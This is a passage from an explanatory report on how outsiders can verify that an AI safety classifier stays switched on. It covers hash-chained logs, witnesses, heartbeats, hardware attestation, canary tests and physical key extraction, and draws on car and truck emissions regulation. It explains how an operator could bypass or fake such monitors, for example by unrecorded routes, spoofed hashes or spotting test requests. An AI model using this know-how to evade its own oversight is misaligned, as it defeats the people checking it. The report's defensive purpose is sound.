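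A company could also keep two logs, each of which would pass every test, and show one to the developer and the other to the regulator. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent this. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a remedy in which a witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed. If the developer and the regulator accept only roots signed by a majority of the same group of witnesses, the company can't maintain two logs without corrupting some of the witnesses.

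At the time of transparency.dev's account, trusted custodians around the world were running 15 small devices as witnesses. These devices witness logs of published software, not AI monitors, but a witness never reads a log's contents, so in principle it could sign a classifier's log just as well. For the same reason, it won't detect that a log is full of nonsense. And as Crosby and Wallach emphasise, an operator who knows that nobody will audit an entry can tamper with it undetected, however good the cryptography.

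### Events that never enter the log

All these methods protect an entry only after the classifier has written it. A company can still let requests bypass the classifier, or replace the classifier with a program that records every dangerous request as harmless. The chain, the counter and the witnesses will then preserve a false log.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an AI agent's own software. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, while a second log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the hash chain's result would be the same in a larger one, because a hash chain has no information about events that never reached it.

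Logging every request, including the harmless ones, makes omissions harder. Unlike a log of blocks, this log should be empty only when nobody is using the model. It also helps to record each decision before acting on it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), about software that approves or refuses AI agents' actions, points out that if the program answers "allow" and then loses the record, the action goes ahead without any evidence. On the company's server, the model should receive a request only once the classifier's decision is safely stored. A crash may then leave a record of a request that was never answered, but not an answered request with no record.

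*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents that involve AI agents, places recorders at points an agent must pass through to act, such as calls to the model or to a tool. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from entry 610 to entry 612 shows that one is missing. *HANSARD* acknowledges that this works only for channels with a recorder. An agent working inside the system normally couldn't open an unrecorded route to the model, but the company's administrators could. Comparing the number of requests the classifier has checked with the number of answers the model has given would reveal such a route, but only if the company can't alter the count of answers.

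A verifier needs evidence about which program is running to rule out a replaced classifier. Without that evidence, a log protected by every method described so far shows only that the company hasn't changed the entries since recording them.

### Heartbeats

A company can stop deposits without falsifying anything by unplugging the connection to the witness. The verifier then can't tell whether the classifier has found nothing, the network has failed or somebody has pulled the cable. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, proved that no analysis can resolve this ambiguity when a verdict depends on evidence from more than one machine. If an attacker blocks a machine's report of a violation, the verifier receives the same evidence as when nothing happens and the machine sends nothing. If it has to answer "violation" or "no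 violation" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of these cases. To avoid both false assurances and false alarms, it must be allowed to answer "unknown".

A heartbeat shortens the time the verifier must wait to learn whether the log is complete. At fixed intervals, the classifier sends a signed message containing the time and the number of the latest entry, even if it has nothing to report. If the 14:00 heartbeat gives entry 431 and the verifier has every entry up to 431, the log is complete to that moment. If the verifier's entries stop at 428, three are missing, even though the ones it holds show no gap. Kekatos and colleagues show that one such message per interval is enough, however busy the machine is. In tests on a swarm of robots whose plans came from a language model, their method never reported a clean record while a violation was hidden, whereas a simpler coordinator did so three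 times.

The proof that a clean record can be trusted assumes that an attacker can block messages but can't make the machines send false ones. That fits a jammed robot, but not a company that controls its own server. The company's signing key again has to be in protected hardware, or its staff could stop the classifier and have another program send the heartbeats. The verifier should also send an unpredictable number for the next heartbeat to include, so that the company can't prepare a month of heartbeats in advance. California's random request to raise the engine speed serves the same purpose.

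Networks also lose messages through ordinary faults. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for AI agents that report their status to a server, marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a message, which allows for one lost message and some delay. With hourly messages, the company would have about two and a half hours before anyone noticed that they had stopped. With a message every minute, it would have 150 seconds, but every brief network fault would raise an alarm.

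The server's records can help explain an outage once it ends. If the numbered entries continued throughout and the counter matches them, only the connection was down. If the entries stop for six hours, either the whole server or just the classifier was off, and telling which requires other evidence, such as how much electricity the server used. As Ganesan notes, an administrator can stop the recording program, but not without leaving a provable gap. Whether the gap matters depends on what the verifier is entitled to do about it.

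A permanently disconnected server can't send heartbeats, but a member of staff could read out its latest log hash over the telephone each day. Schneier and Kelsey describe starting a log in a similar way, by courier or by reading 22 digits over the telephone. They warn that this short code doesn't resist someone who is free to invent both versions of a message. A company writing its own log can do that, so the staff member would need to read out the full SHA-256 hash. It is usually written as 64 characters, which are tedious but possible to read aloud. Between calls, the verifier's answer remains "unknown".

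### An incident flag, counters and readiness

The logs described so far help a verifier who has time to read them. Car inspectors need an answer in a couple of minutes, and the designs that meet this need would also suit a server.

The counterpart of a permanent code is an incident flag, which the monitor raises when the classifier crashes, a deposit fails or somebody changes the threshold. It should come down only after a self-test has passed. A TPM can store bits that an administrator can set but never clear, which is secure but too harsh, since one crash in January would mark the server forever. Two counters that only increase would work better:

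open incidents = incidents recorded − incidents resolved

The flag is up whenever the result is above zero. When the monitor passes its self-test, the second counter catches up and the flag comes down, but the total remains. A verifier can therefore see that the server has had 40 incidents this year even if all are now resolved, whereas a car's permanent code is gone once the car erases it.

A TPM can restrict who raises the second counter by requiring a signature from a particular key before it accepts a change, as Arthur and colleagues explain. A company that held this key would be like a driver who can erase permanent codes, so the key should belong to the verifier or to a self-test program in protected hardware. An attacker could delete the counter and create another with a weaker rule, but the TPM derives a counter's name partly from its rule, so a verifier who checks the name would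 notice.

The monitor could also open an incident every time it starts and resolve it only after its self-test passes. If an administrator stopped the monitor for an afternoon, restarting it would then create an incident record, even if the monitor had no chance to write anything when it stopped.

A verifier would also want to know how much the server has done since its last reset. A clean log is weak evidence if somebody reinstalled the monitor this morning and it has checked only 12 requests. Resets can have innocent causes, and a licence that requires prompt updates makes some resets unavoidable. The total number of resets would help the verifier distinguish a company that installs a few updates a year from one that resets its monitor before every inspection.

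A script can easily inflate a simple count of requests by sending 10,000 harmless questions overnight. A monitor could also count the days on which it handled ordinary traffic, just as cars count warm-up cycles as well as miles. Faking the record would then take longer, though it would still be possible.

Finally, a readiness status would list which parts of the monitor have passed a test since the reset:

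| Part | Test | What an incomplete result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Input route | A test request enters where staff requests do and reaches the classifier | Requests are taking another route |
| Classifier | A planted request in each category of danger gets the right answer | Someone has changed the policy or the threshold |
| Blocking | The model never receives the blocked test request | The classifier is recording but not blocking |
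| Log | The test appears as the next numbered entry | The disk is full or logging is off |
| Outside deposit | The witness returns a signature | The connection is down |

If regulators have to excuse an incomplete test, they should specify which one, as in car inspections, instead of letting the operator choose. Each category of danger also needs its own test. Staff at an ordinary company may never ask about biological weapons, so normal use may never exercise that part of the classifier.

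A server is easier to test than a car in one respect, because it can run every test in the table within minutes, while a car may need days of driving to finish its self-tests. A strict rule would therefore barely burden an honest company, and regulators would have little reason to allow exceptions for long. However, the company may know when a quick on-demand test is happening and can adjust its behavior.

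### What can a company prove without showing its prompts?

A law firm's blocked prompts may contain client secrets, and a list of every request an employee was refused could ruin that person's career over a false alarm.

Much of the checking doesn't require reading the entries. Schneier and Kelsey compute their chain over the encrypted entries, so a verifier who sees only encrypted text can confirm that none is missing or altered. Each entry has its own decryption key, derived partly from the entry's type. A regulator could receive only the keys for weapons-related blocks. In the original scheme, though, whoever holds the first key, *A*₀, can work out all the decryption keys. The company probably wouldn't want the developer to be able to do this, so it could give *A*₀ to a neutral party, or encrypt the text with its own key before the entry is logged.

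A hash can also reveal the prompt behind it, because prompts are often short or predictable and a verifier could hash a few million likely ones and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this. The company keeps the number secret and reveals it only when it has to disclose that entry.

With these precautions, a company can prove that the log has 39,785 entries, that the first 20,000 are the same as in June, and that a particular entry is in the log. Crosby and Wallach also label the branches of their tree with information about the entries below. If the labels record the type of danger, the company can produce every weapons-related block and prove that it hasn't held any back, without revealing the others. The same method lets a company delete old entries under an agreed policy and prove that it removed no others. This would help where privacy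 law requires a company to discard personal data after a fixed period.

None of this can show that the classifier judged a prompt correctly. To check that, a person, or a program that the verifier trusts, has to read the text. A reasonable compromise is for the verifier to pick a few entries at random and have an auditor read them at the company's office. The company can't substitute milder prompts, because they wouldn't match the hashes it has already deposited.

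If the classifier contacts the witness after every block, even deposits without any text reveal when blocks happen, such as a burst at three in the morning. Sending deposits on a fixed schedule hides the timing, and encrypting the entry count so that only the verifier can read it hides how much business the company does. But a fixed schedule restores the gap between deposits in which the company can rewrite its latest entries. With a deposit every minute, that gap is short enough that most companies could have the privacy with very little loss of security.

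## How can an outsider check that the approved monitor is running?

Since July 19, 2021, California's inspection has also checked what software a car's engine computer is running. A shop that loads its own program can make the diagnostics ignore a missing catalyst. Checking readiness monitors and permanent codes doesn't detect this, because the altered program never records a fault.

The check uses two items that the reader collects through the port. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications* defines the calibration identifier as the manufacturer's name for the program, and the calibration verification number as a code calculated from the program itself. Changing the program changes the verification number, so a modified program that keeps its old name no longer matches the number on file. *California Smog Inspectors to Check for Illegally Tuned Vehicles*,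 from the aftermarket parts association's SEMA News, likens the identifier to a file name and the verification number to a checksum.

The state first needed a list of correct numbers. It had the authority to run the check from 2013, began collecting data from inspected cars in 2015, and based its pass and fail criteria on that data. The Bureau expected 5 to 10 cars a day to fail, or roughly one in 3,300 to 6,700, given about a million inspections a month. That rate may be low partly because owners can restore the original software before an inspection. A car that fails has to return to the manufacturer's software or to a version the Air Resources Board has approved.

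Owners who haven't tampered with anything can also fail the check. On some 2018 Chevrolet Equinox and Traverse models, the engine computer gives the wrong verification number because of a manufacturer's mistake, and the California Bureau of Automotive Repair tells inspectors to send these vehicles for a recall repair. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Referee Referral*, a truck whose data don't match a certified configuration must go to a Referee for an inspection after repairs, even if its owner bought it used and doesn't know what was changed.

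The check is weak because the suspect computer calculates its own number. An altered program or a simulator can report the original program's number. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of vehicles that communicate with traffic signals, acknowledges this weakness in its test device, a small computer that sends a hash of its software. Attacker-controlled software can replace the hash with the expected value, so the study excludes such forgeries from its threat model.

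The company in the running example could do the same. The developer could ask the server for the hash of its classifier, but this would catch only an operator who didn't expect the question, because a program that approves every request can send back the real classifier's hash.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation fixes this by having protected hardware, rather than the software under suspicion, report what is running. *TRACES* (2024), a paper on auditing small embedded devices, describes the usual exchange. The verifier sends a random challenge, and a trusted component on the device computes a signed report on the device's software. The device sends the report back, and the verifier compares it with the expected value.

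On the company's server, the process begins when the machine starts. Each program hashes the next one before handing over control, and adds the hash to the chained register in the security chip:

*m*ᵢ = H(*m*ᵢ₋₁, H(programᵢ))

For example, the firmware hashes the operating system, and the operating system hashes the classifier. If the company has replaced the classifier, the register's final value differs from the expected one. The replacement can't correct the value once it is running, because no software can set the register back without restarting the machine. The company must not be able to change the first program, because no earlier program hashes it.

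The developer then sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register's value. As with heartbeats, the random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. The signing key stays inside the chip, and a certificate from the chip's manufacturer shows that the key belongs to genuine hardware.

Finally, the developer looks up the value in a list of approved software. *SEDAT* (2021), a verification tool for machines with such chips, also collects a log of each firmware and software component loaded, so the verifier can see which one is wrong. A machine fails verification if its hardware, firmware or software doesn't match.

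The developer can leave the comparison to a third party. *RFC 9334*, an architecture from the internet standards body IETF, separates the party that checks the evidence from the party that relies on the result. An auditing firm could therefore examine the company's full software list and tell the developer only whether the server passed.

Keeping the reference list current is tedious. A security update to the operating system changes the final value, so a company that installs the update on the first day would fail the check until the developer adds the new version to the list. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current the list is, as well as on the particular hardware and the trust placed in its manufacturer.

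A company could also reinstall an older version of the classifier that has a flaw, such as letting a certain kind of request through. Because that version is genuine software from the developer, the developer has to remove it from the list. The machine can also store the lowest permitted version number in a counter that only increases, and refuse to start anything older. Oesch and colleagues point out that these measures establish only that a version is approved. A bad classifier shipped by the developer will still pass every check.

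Attestation has two other gaps. First, it covers only what the designer chose to measure. If the blocking threshold is in an unmeasured settings file, the company can raise it until nothing is blocked and still produce a perfect report. The machine therefore has to hash the policy question and the threshold too. Second, a start-up measurement describes the software as it was loaded, so it won't reveal that somebody exploited a bug in the running classifier an hour later. Repeating the measurement narrows this gap, but as *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* notes about its own periodic checks, the result is only as fresh as the last cycle.

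*A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) proposes something similar for cars. A car's computers periodically challenge one another, and the protected area of each processor releases a secret answer only if its own check of the software has succeeded. The scheme is meant to find and repair hacked components, but an inspector's reader could in principle send such a challenge too, and a shop's altered program couldn't answer it by copying a published number.

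### Making the model depend on the monitor

A company could pass all these checks and still send its staff's requests to the model by a route that bypasses the classifier, so the developer needs evidence that the model's answers have gone through the classifier.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for this. They put the monitor inside a wrapper program through which all of an AI agent's inputs and outputs must pass, and ran the wrapper in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or change. For each request *x* and response *r*, the hardware signs a document containing the measurement of the wrapper and a commitment to both texts:

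*d* = H(*x*, *r*)

A user who receives a response can recompute *d*, check the signature and confirm that this response came through this wrapper. The researchers simulated three kinds of cheating by changing a line of the monitor's code 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should. These tests show that the implementation works, but they give little evidence about how it would handle cleverer attacks.

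Running inside the protected area made responses and monitor checks 25 to 38 percent slower, and each signature added a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost $0.19 an hour, about 18 times as much as the smallest machine that could run the agent unprotected ($0.01 an hour), but this is trivial compared with the cost of a server that runs a large model.

Jin and colleagues designed the system for a user who wants to check that an agent's developer runs the advertised monitor, and who can reject any response that arrives without a signed proof. But the users of the company's server are its own staff, and an employee who wants a blocked question answered won't complain that the proof is missing.

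The model therefore has to be useless outside the wrapper. The developer can withhold the model or its decryption key from any machine that fails attestation. Oesch and colleagues consider this gatekeeping the most useful role of protected hardware on edge devices. If the developer ships the weights encrypted and releases the key only to a protected area that contains both the classifier and the model, the company has no usable copy to run without the classifier. This can't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download a second copy that needs no key.

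The protected area also has to include the graphics processor, where most of the model's computation runs. Oesch and colleagues warn that measuring only the main processor gives no information about the accelerator attached to it. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) covers both processors by combining Intel's protected virtual machines with the protected mode of an Nvidia H100. It is meant for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the EU's AI Act requires. Before an AI agent acts, for example by sending an email, a monitor compares the action with a list of what the task permits and blocks anything not on it. The hardware signs a record of each action and decision, which several regulators can check independently without seeing the model's weights.

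Duddu and colleagues report an overhead below 1 percent, but that covers only the attestations. The comparable figure for Jin and colleagues' text monitor is about 3 percent, and most of their slowdown comes from encryption and the extra network steps inside the protected area. A company whose staff are waiting for a written answer can tolerate either overhead.

The wrapper itself can have bugs. An agent that can run arbitrary commands inside it may be able to bypass the monitor without changing anything the hardware measured. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers insert only text instructions, not programs. They also found that Llama Guard 3, one of the monitors they tested, caught just 54 percent of unsafe content, and they insist that nobody should advertise their proof as a proof of safety. Such a proof is most convincing when the monitor's code is public, but an operator can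 then study the code to find requests the monitor misses.

### Checking a few layers at a time

Phones have much less protected memory than servers. The protected area of a typical phone processor holds 10 to 32 megabytes, while a language model may need several gigabytes, so *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks a few randomly chosen parts of the model at a time.

One method is meant to stop a reseller from replacing the model that a manufacturer installed on a device. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Before the device ships, the manufacturer slightly adjusts every layer so that its output on certain secret texts encodes a hidden signature, or watermark. The signature averages 20 bits per layer, with fewer bits in the layers where changes would do the most harm.

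On the device, the model runs in ordinary memory. After every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that it generates, a timer in the protected area triggers a check. The protected area picks several layers at random, copies them in, runs them on the stored inputs and reads out their signatures. If any bit of a signature is wrong, the protected area resets the device. If no layers arrive in time, the software that supervises the operating system stops the model.

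Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters. The check slowed them by 8 to 9 percent on average and raised energy use by about 7 percent. Running the entire model inside the protected area, one segment at a time, increased the time per token by 473 or 626 percent, depending on the compression level. The watermarks barely affected quality. Every watermarked layer passed the check. Unmarked models matched 56 to 81 percent of the bits by chance, but none of their layers passed. When the researchers retrained four of the 32 layers in one model, only those four failed.

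Whether sampling is good enough depends on how long the tampering continues. If a model has *M* layers, somebody has altered *t* of them, and each round checks *k*, the probability of escaping *r* rounds is

P(escape) = [C(*M* − *t*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)]^*r*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Take the hardest case for the verifier, with one altered layer out of 32 and four checked each time. The formula reduces to

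P(escape) = (28 / 32)^*r* = 0.875^*r*

| Rounds | Chance that the altered layer escapes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% |
| 20 | 6.9% |
| 50 | 0.13% |

On average the check finds the altered layer in the eighth round, after about 800 tokens. A chatbot produces that many in roughly a page of text. A classifier that answers each request with a single "yes" or "no" would need 800 requests, which would take about two hours on a server that handles 10,000 requests a day. An operator may need to change only the last layer to turn every answer into "acceptable", so a sensible designer would check that layer every time and sample the others.

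The calculation also assumes that the operator can't predict which layers come next, or restore the original in time for the check. *AttestLLM* makes the selection inside the protected area and relies on the operating system to report any change to the memory that holds the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the operating system is trustworthy. This is reasonable for a phone whose owner can't alter the system, but the company's administrators control the operating system on their server, so the design would fail there unless attestation also covered the operating system.

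The company's server has little need for sampling, because a classifier that fits on one graphics card can run entirely inside a protected area like the one in *KNOX*. A plain hash of each sampled layer should also detect changes to a monitor as well as a watermark does, with the same arithmetic and no adjustment to the model. The lasting value of the work is in showing that a small device can run frequent checks with little overhead.

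### Canary tests

Besides examining the software, a verifier can test its behavior by sending a request that the classifier should block and checking whether it does. The Bureau of Automotive Repair tests inspectors this way, using undercover cars in which its staff have planted a defect. An inspector who passes the car has either cheated or done the job badly.

Suppose the company switches its classifier off for a share *q* of requests, and the verifier sends *n* canary tests at random. The chance that at least one arrives while the classifier is off is

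P(caught) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the classifier is off for 5 percent of requests, 60 tests give 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954, or about a 95 percent chance of catching the company. The number of tests needed rises quickly as the gaps get smaller:

| Share of requests with the classifier off | Tests needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

To have about a 95% chance of catching a classifier that is off for some share of requests, a verifier needs roughly three divided by that share in tests, or 60 tests if the share is 5%. A server that handles 10,000 requests a day can easily process 60 more, but only about 10 of its daily requests are truly dangerous, so 60 dangerous test requests in one afternoon would be conspicuous. If the verifier sends two a day instead, it needs a month. In that month, the company could get answers to about 15 dangerous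 requests by switching the classifier off at random, and to many more by choosing when to switch it off.

The formula works only if the company can't tell a test from ordinary traffic. If the tests always come from the auditor's account, the company can leave the classifier on for that account and off for everyone else, and the auditor will find nothing in 10,000 tests. The company can also recognise tests that arrive only in office hours or come from a published list. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions. The auditor therefore needs accounts that look like those of ordinary staff, in several departments and active at odd hours, and the licence has to permit this. Even then, the administrators may notice an account that belongs to nobody they know. Tests sent by a few real employees who agree to help would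 be harder to spot.

The results can also be hard to interpret, because the classifier in the earlier example misses 10 percent of dangerous requests even when it works properly. Out of 60 randomly chosen dangerous requests, it would miss about 6. Switching it off 5 percent of the time would raise that to about 9, a difference that chance alone could produce. The verifier can avoid this problem by first trying each test on its own copy of the classifier and keeping only those that the copy blocks with a score well above the threshold. A single miss on one of these tests is then strong evidence that something has changed.

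A tester may also mistake the model's own refusal for the classifier's, and conclude that the classifier is running when it is off. If the classifier is off and the model does answer, the test itself produces the dangerous text that the classifier was meant to block.

The verifier can avoid both difficulties by testing with harmless requests that the classifier wrongly blocks. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, its developer has a large supply of ordinary work requests that it reliably blocks. The model would answer them without the classifier, so an answer shows that the classifier is off, and the answer harms nobody. The developer would have to find new ones whenever it improved the classifier. These requests also wouldn't show whether the classifier still recognises real dangers, so the verifier should mix in some genuinely dangerous ones.

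Canary tests and attestation make up for each other's weaknesses. A canary test can reveal that a route bypasses the classifier even when the classifier's attestation is perfect. It can't find a second copy of the model that only a few people in the company know about, but making the model's decryption key depend on attestation should prevent such a copy.

### Seals, enclosures and purpose-built chips

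Attestation depends on a key inside a chip that the company owns. Physical protection can make the key harder to reach, or at least make an attempt visible. The simplest measure is a numbered seal across the server's case, which the verifier photographs and compares with the photo at the next visit. The seal is cheap, but the verifier can't detect tampering between visits, and technicians have to break the seal for repairs such as replacing a fan. An enclosure with sensors reacts to tampering immediately, but risks the false alarms described earlier.

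Oesch and colleagues describe programmable chips with built-in protections such as voltage and temperature sensors, disabled debugging ports and keys that erase themselves when the chip detects tampering. These protections vary a lot between products. The Starbleed attack defeated both the encryption and the authenticity checks on two older families of programmable chips, using only the interface through which engineers load a design. The attackers didn't have to open anything, so a seal on the case would have helped only if it also covered the connector.

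A more ambitious idea is to give the monitor its own hardware. In *3D Guard-Layer*, Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025) propose stacking a second layer of silicon directly onto the AI chip in a device such as a drone or a car. This layer would run its own smaller models, watch the main chip's inputs, outputs, temperature and activity, and take over if it detected an attack. The proposal is mainly meant to handle outside attackers and lost network connections. But an administrator would also find a monitor on separate silicon much harder to stop than a program on the same computer as the AI, as long as the layer didn't accept the administrator's commands. The design is still a proposal, and a manufacturer would have to add the layer before selling the chip.

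The same is true of many "hardware-enabled mechanisms", functions that governments or developers could ask chipmakers to build into AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which came out of a workshop in August 2024, examines four kinds:

| Mechanism | What the chip would do | Use in checking a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable training and inference | Support trustworthy reports about the work it has done | Could show that an approved model and classifier handled a request |
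| Verifiable cluster configuration | Prove which other chips it is connected to | Could reveal unexpected hardware beside the approved server |
| Location verification | Report where it is | Could show that the server hasn't left the building named in the licence |
| Offline licensing | Run only while it has a valid licence | Could make renewal depend on a good attestation report |

The last column goes beyond the workshop's main concerns, which were large training runs and export controls on chips. Offline licensing looks the most useful for monitors, because it gives the company a reason to keep submitting reports. The workshop's report suggests that chipmakers might want such mechanisms to enforce their own contracts. Nvidia's customers, for example, have linked large numbers of gaming chips to train AI, in breach of its terms of service.

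High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. But the rules would also miss phones, cameras and probably many small company servers. The workshop's report lists the remaining obstacles as physical attacks by well-funded opponents, the privacy of chip owners, cost, and the long lead time before new designs reach the market. These measures also don't help with hardware that companies have already bought.

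### What is left when the company holds the machine

Protected hardware was developed largely so that customers could use a cloud company's computers without trusting its staff. The expected attacker there has an administrator's password but is unlikely to take the server apart. Many designs still assume this kind of attacker. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and Jin and colleagues trust Amazon, which owned the machine they used. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many studies have found ways around the hardware's isolation on edge devices, though they agree that the isolation makes attacks harder.

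Research in 2025 and 2026 has made the assumption look weak for a company that keeps the server in its own building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access to a machine and equipment costing less than $1,000, they recovered secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can forge a report that the approved classifier is running when it isn't. The researchers also used stolen keys to undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's graphics processors, and *KNOX* relies on the same kind of Intel and Nvidia protection. Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this sort. The 2026 attack on rollback counters by Werling and colleagues also required physical access to the machine.

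These results change the earlier picture of attackers in two ways. First, an attack that costs less than a good laptop is no longer limited to laboratories, although it still takes real skill. Second, physical attacks can spread. If the developer accepts a signature from any genuine chip, dozens of companies can use one stolen key to forge reports until the manufacturer revokes the key. The developer can prevent most of this by recording a specific chip's identity in each licence and accepting reports only from that chip, so that every dishonest company would have to attack its own server.

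Attestation still makes the monitor harder to replace. One administrator, working alone from home, could otherwise swap out the classifier in a few minutes. To defeat attestation, somebody has to shut the server down, open it, attach unusual equipment and extract a key, which probably requires outside expertise and means that several people know about it. The shutdown also leaves a gap in the heartbeats, and opening the case breaks any seal. A company that was just tired of false alarms would be very unlikely to do all this. One that badly wants the blocked answers might, and a government certainly could.

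The most practical remedy for such operators may be to give administrative access and physical access to different organisations. If a company keeps its server in a data centre run by an independent firm, its staff can still administer the server, but only the firm's technicians can open it, and they have no reason to want the classifier removed. This restores the arrangement that protected hardware was designed for, and many companies already rent space in such buildings. It doesn't help with a phone, a drone or a classified military network, where the operator will always have physical access to the machine. In those cases a verifier should ask the manufacturer, as Oesch and colleagues advise, which physical attacks it has tested, which it has prevented and which it has ruled out of scope.

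## When may a monitor be switched off, and what should the system do then?

A monitor can stop on a machine whose operator has done nothing wrong. A graphics card burns out, an update goes badly, or a builder cuts the cable that carries the heartbeats to the verifier. The designer has to decide beforehand what the AI system does next. An electric lock on a fire exit usually opens when the power fails, because people may need to get out, while a bank vault stays shut. Engineers call the first design fail-open and the second fail-closed. On the company's server, a fail-open model keeps answering without its classifier, and a fail-closed model stops until the classifier is back. Two milder responses lie between these:

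| Response | Truck whose exhaust treatment has failed | Server whose classifier has stopped | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Drives normally | Answers everything | Nobody has a reason to fix the fault |
| Warn | Sounds a buzzer | Shows staff an alert | People can ignore it |
| Lose functions by degrees | Top speed falls over several days | Loses its tools, then most of its capacity | Honest operators pay for faulty sensors |
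| Stop | Crawls at 5 mph | Answers nothing | Harms anyone who depends on it |

American truck regulators started at the bottom of this table and have been moving up it.

### Why trucks slow down

Most modern diesel trucks spray a urea solution called diesel exhaust fluid into their exhaust. A catalyst uses it to break down nitrogen oxides, which otherwise form smog and fine particles. A truck would drive about as well without the fluid, so its owner could stop buying it. To prevent this, regulators had manufacturers program engines to lose power or speed when the fluid ran out or was of poor quality, or when the system detected tampering.

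According to the California Air Resources Board (2026), in comments opposing the latest changes, federal guidance from 2007 to 2013 meant that a truck could be slowed to 5 mph four hours after its engine detected a fault. A 2023 rule set a gentler schedule for engines from model year 2027 on. In August 2025 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also relaxed the limits for trucks already on the road (*Trucks, Parts, Service*, *EPA announces end to 5-mph DEF derates for new and existing trucks*). In July 2026 it proposed ending the limits for new engines altogether.

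| Rule | First response | Final response |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of 2007–2013 | Varied | 5 mph after 4 hours |
| 2023 rule, fast trucks | 65 mph at once | 25 mph after 164 hours |
| August 2025 guidance, existing heavy trucks | 15% less torque after 650 miles or 10 hours | 25 mph after 8,400 miles or 160 hours |
| July 2026 proposal, empty tank | A 90-second sound about three hours before the tank empties | The same sound every hour |

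The 2023 schedule counts only hours when the engine isn't idling, so a long-haul driver who drives the legal maximum of 11 hours a day has about 15 working days to get a repair. But a vehicle that averages less than 15 mph, such as a city refuse truck, reaches the final limit after 30 hours, presumably because its driver would hardly notice a 55 mph limit.

### The case for ending the power cuts

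The EPA's main argument is that the cuts often punish people who have kept their tanks full, because the truck also slows down when a sensor fails or a replacement part is out of stock. The agency says it has heard from people who lost harvests or were stranded with their goods, and its administrator says truckers and farmers in all 50 states complained about the fluid. In its fact sheet on the proposal, *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), the agency promises to make sudden speed losses and shutdowns "a thing of the past". Domonoske (2026) reports in *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules* that truckers have called the cuts disruptive.

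Manufacturers broadly agree that the response to a fault should be milder, but they want to keep the system. Their trade association urged the agency to finish the rule by the end of the year and to reduce unnecessary downtime, according to CCJ's *EPA proposes to end DEF derates for good, scale back warranty requirements*. But its president told Congress that removing the fluid from these engines entirely could cause catastrophic failures, the law firm Van Ness Feldman notes in *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-Era Heavy-Duty Truck Rules*.

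The EPA attributes the proposal's best-known number, a saving of $12 billion, to shorter warranties on emission parts, so it has little to do with switching off monitors. As the California Air Resources Board points out, those parts include the sensors whose failures led to the complaints, so owners would more often have to pay for a bad sensor themselves.

The evidence that failures are widespread is also thin. In February 2026 the EPA demanded failure and warranty data from 14 manufacturers, which is the right way to find out, but California's regulators say the EPA did not publish the results with its proposal. They want a proper survey of fleets first. Thousands of complaints could come from a common defect or from a small share of a very large fleet, which would call for different remedies.

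### What might happen without them

Under the US EPA's proposal for heavy-duty diesel engines, a driver who ignores an empty exhaust fluid tank would hear a buzzer for 90 seconds an hour, or 2.5 percent of the time. DieselNet's *US EPA proposes to relax 2027 emission requirements for heavy-duty engines* (2026) adds that the buzzer would sound less often for poor fluid or tampering. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, argues in *EPN Comments on Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that this makes pollution control "effectively voluntary".

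A few drivers could do a lot of damage. If a share *t* of trucks runs without the fluid and each of them emits *m* times as much nitrogen oxide as a compliant truck, the fleet's emissions relative to full compliance are

1 + *t*(*m* − 1)

The California Air Resources Board puts *m* at roughly 100. It assumes that 2 percent of trucks have tampered systems now and that 4.4 percent would without the power cuts. The fleet's emissions would rise from about 3 to 5.4 times the compliant level, an 80 percent increase caused by one truck in 42. The Board's full model, which accounts for truck age, predicts about 180,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides and 1,521 extra deaths in California from 2027 to 2050.

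*Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), by the Environmental Defense Fund and others, eight environmental groups in all, assumes in its national forecasts that an engine without the fluid emits either 4 or 7 grams per horsepower-hour. That is 114 or 200 times the 2027 standard of 0.035 grams and 20 or 35 times the standard for 2026 engines, so the factor of 100 fits new trucks better than old ones.

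| Share of trucks not using the fluid | Extra nitrogen oxides (million tons) | Premature deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4–4.3 | 16,200–37,300 |
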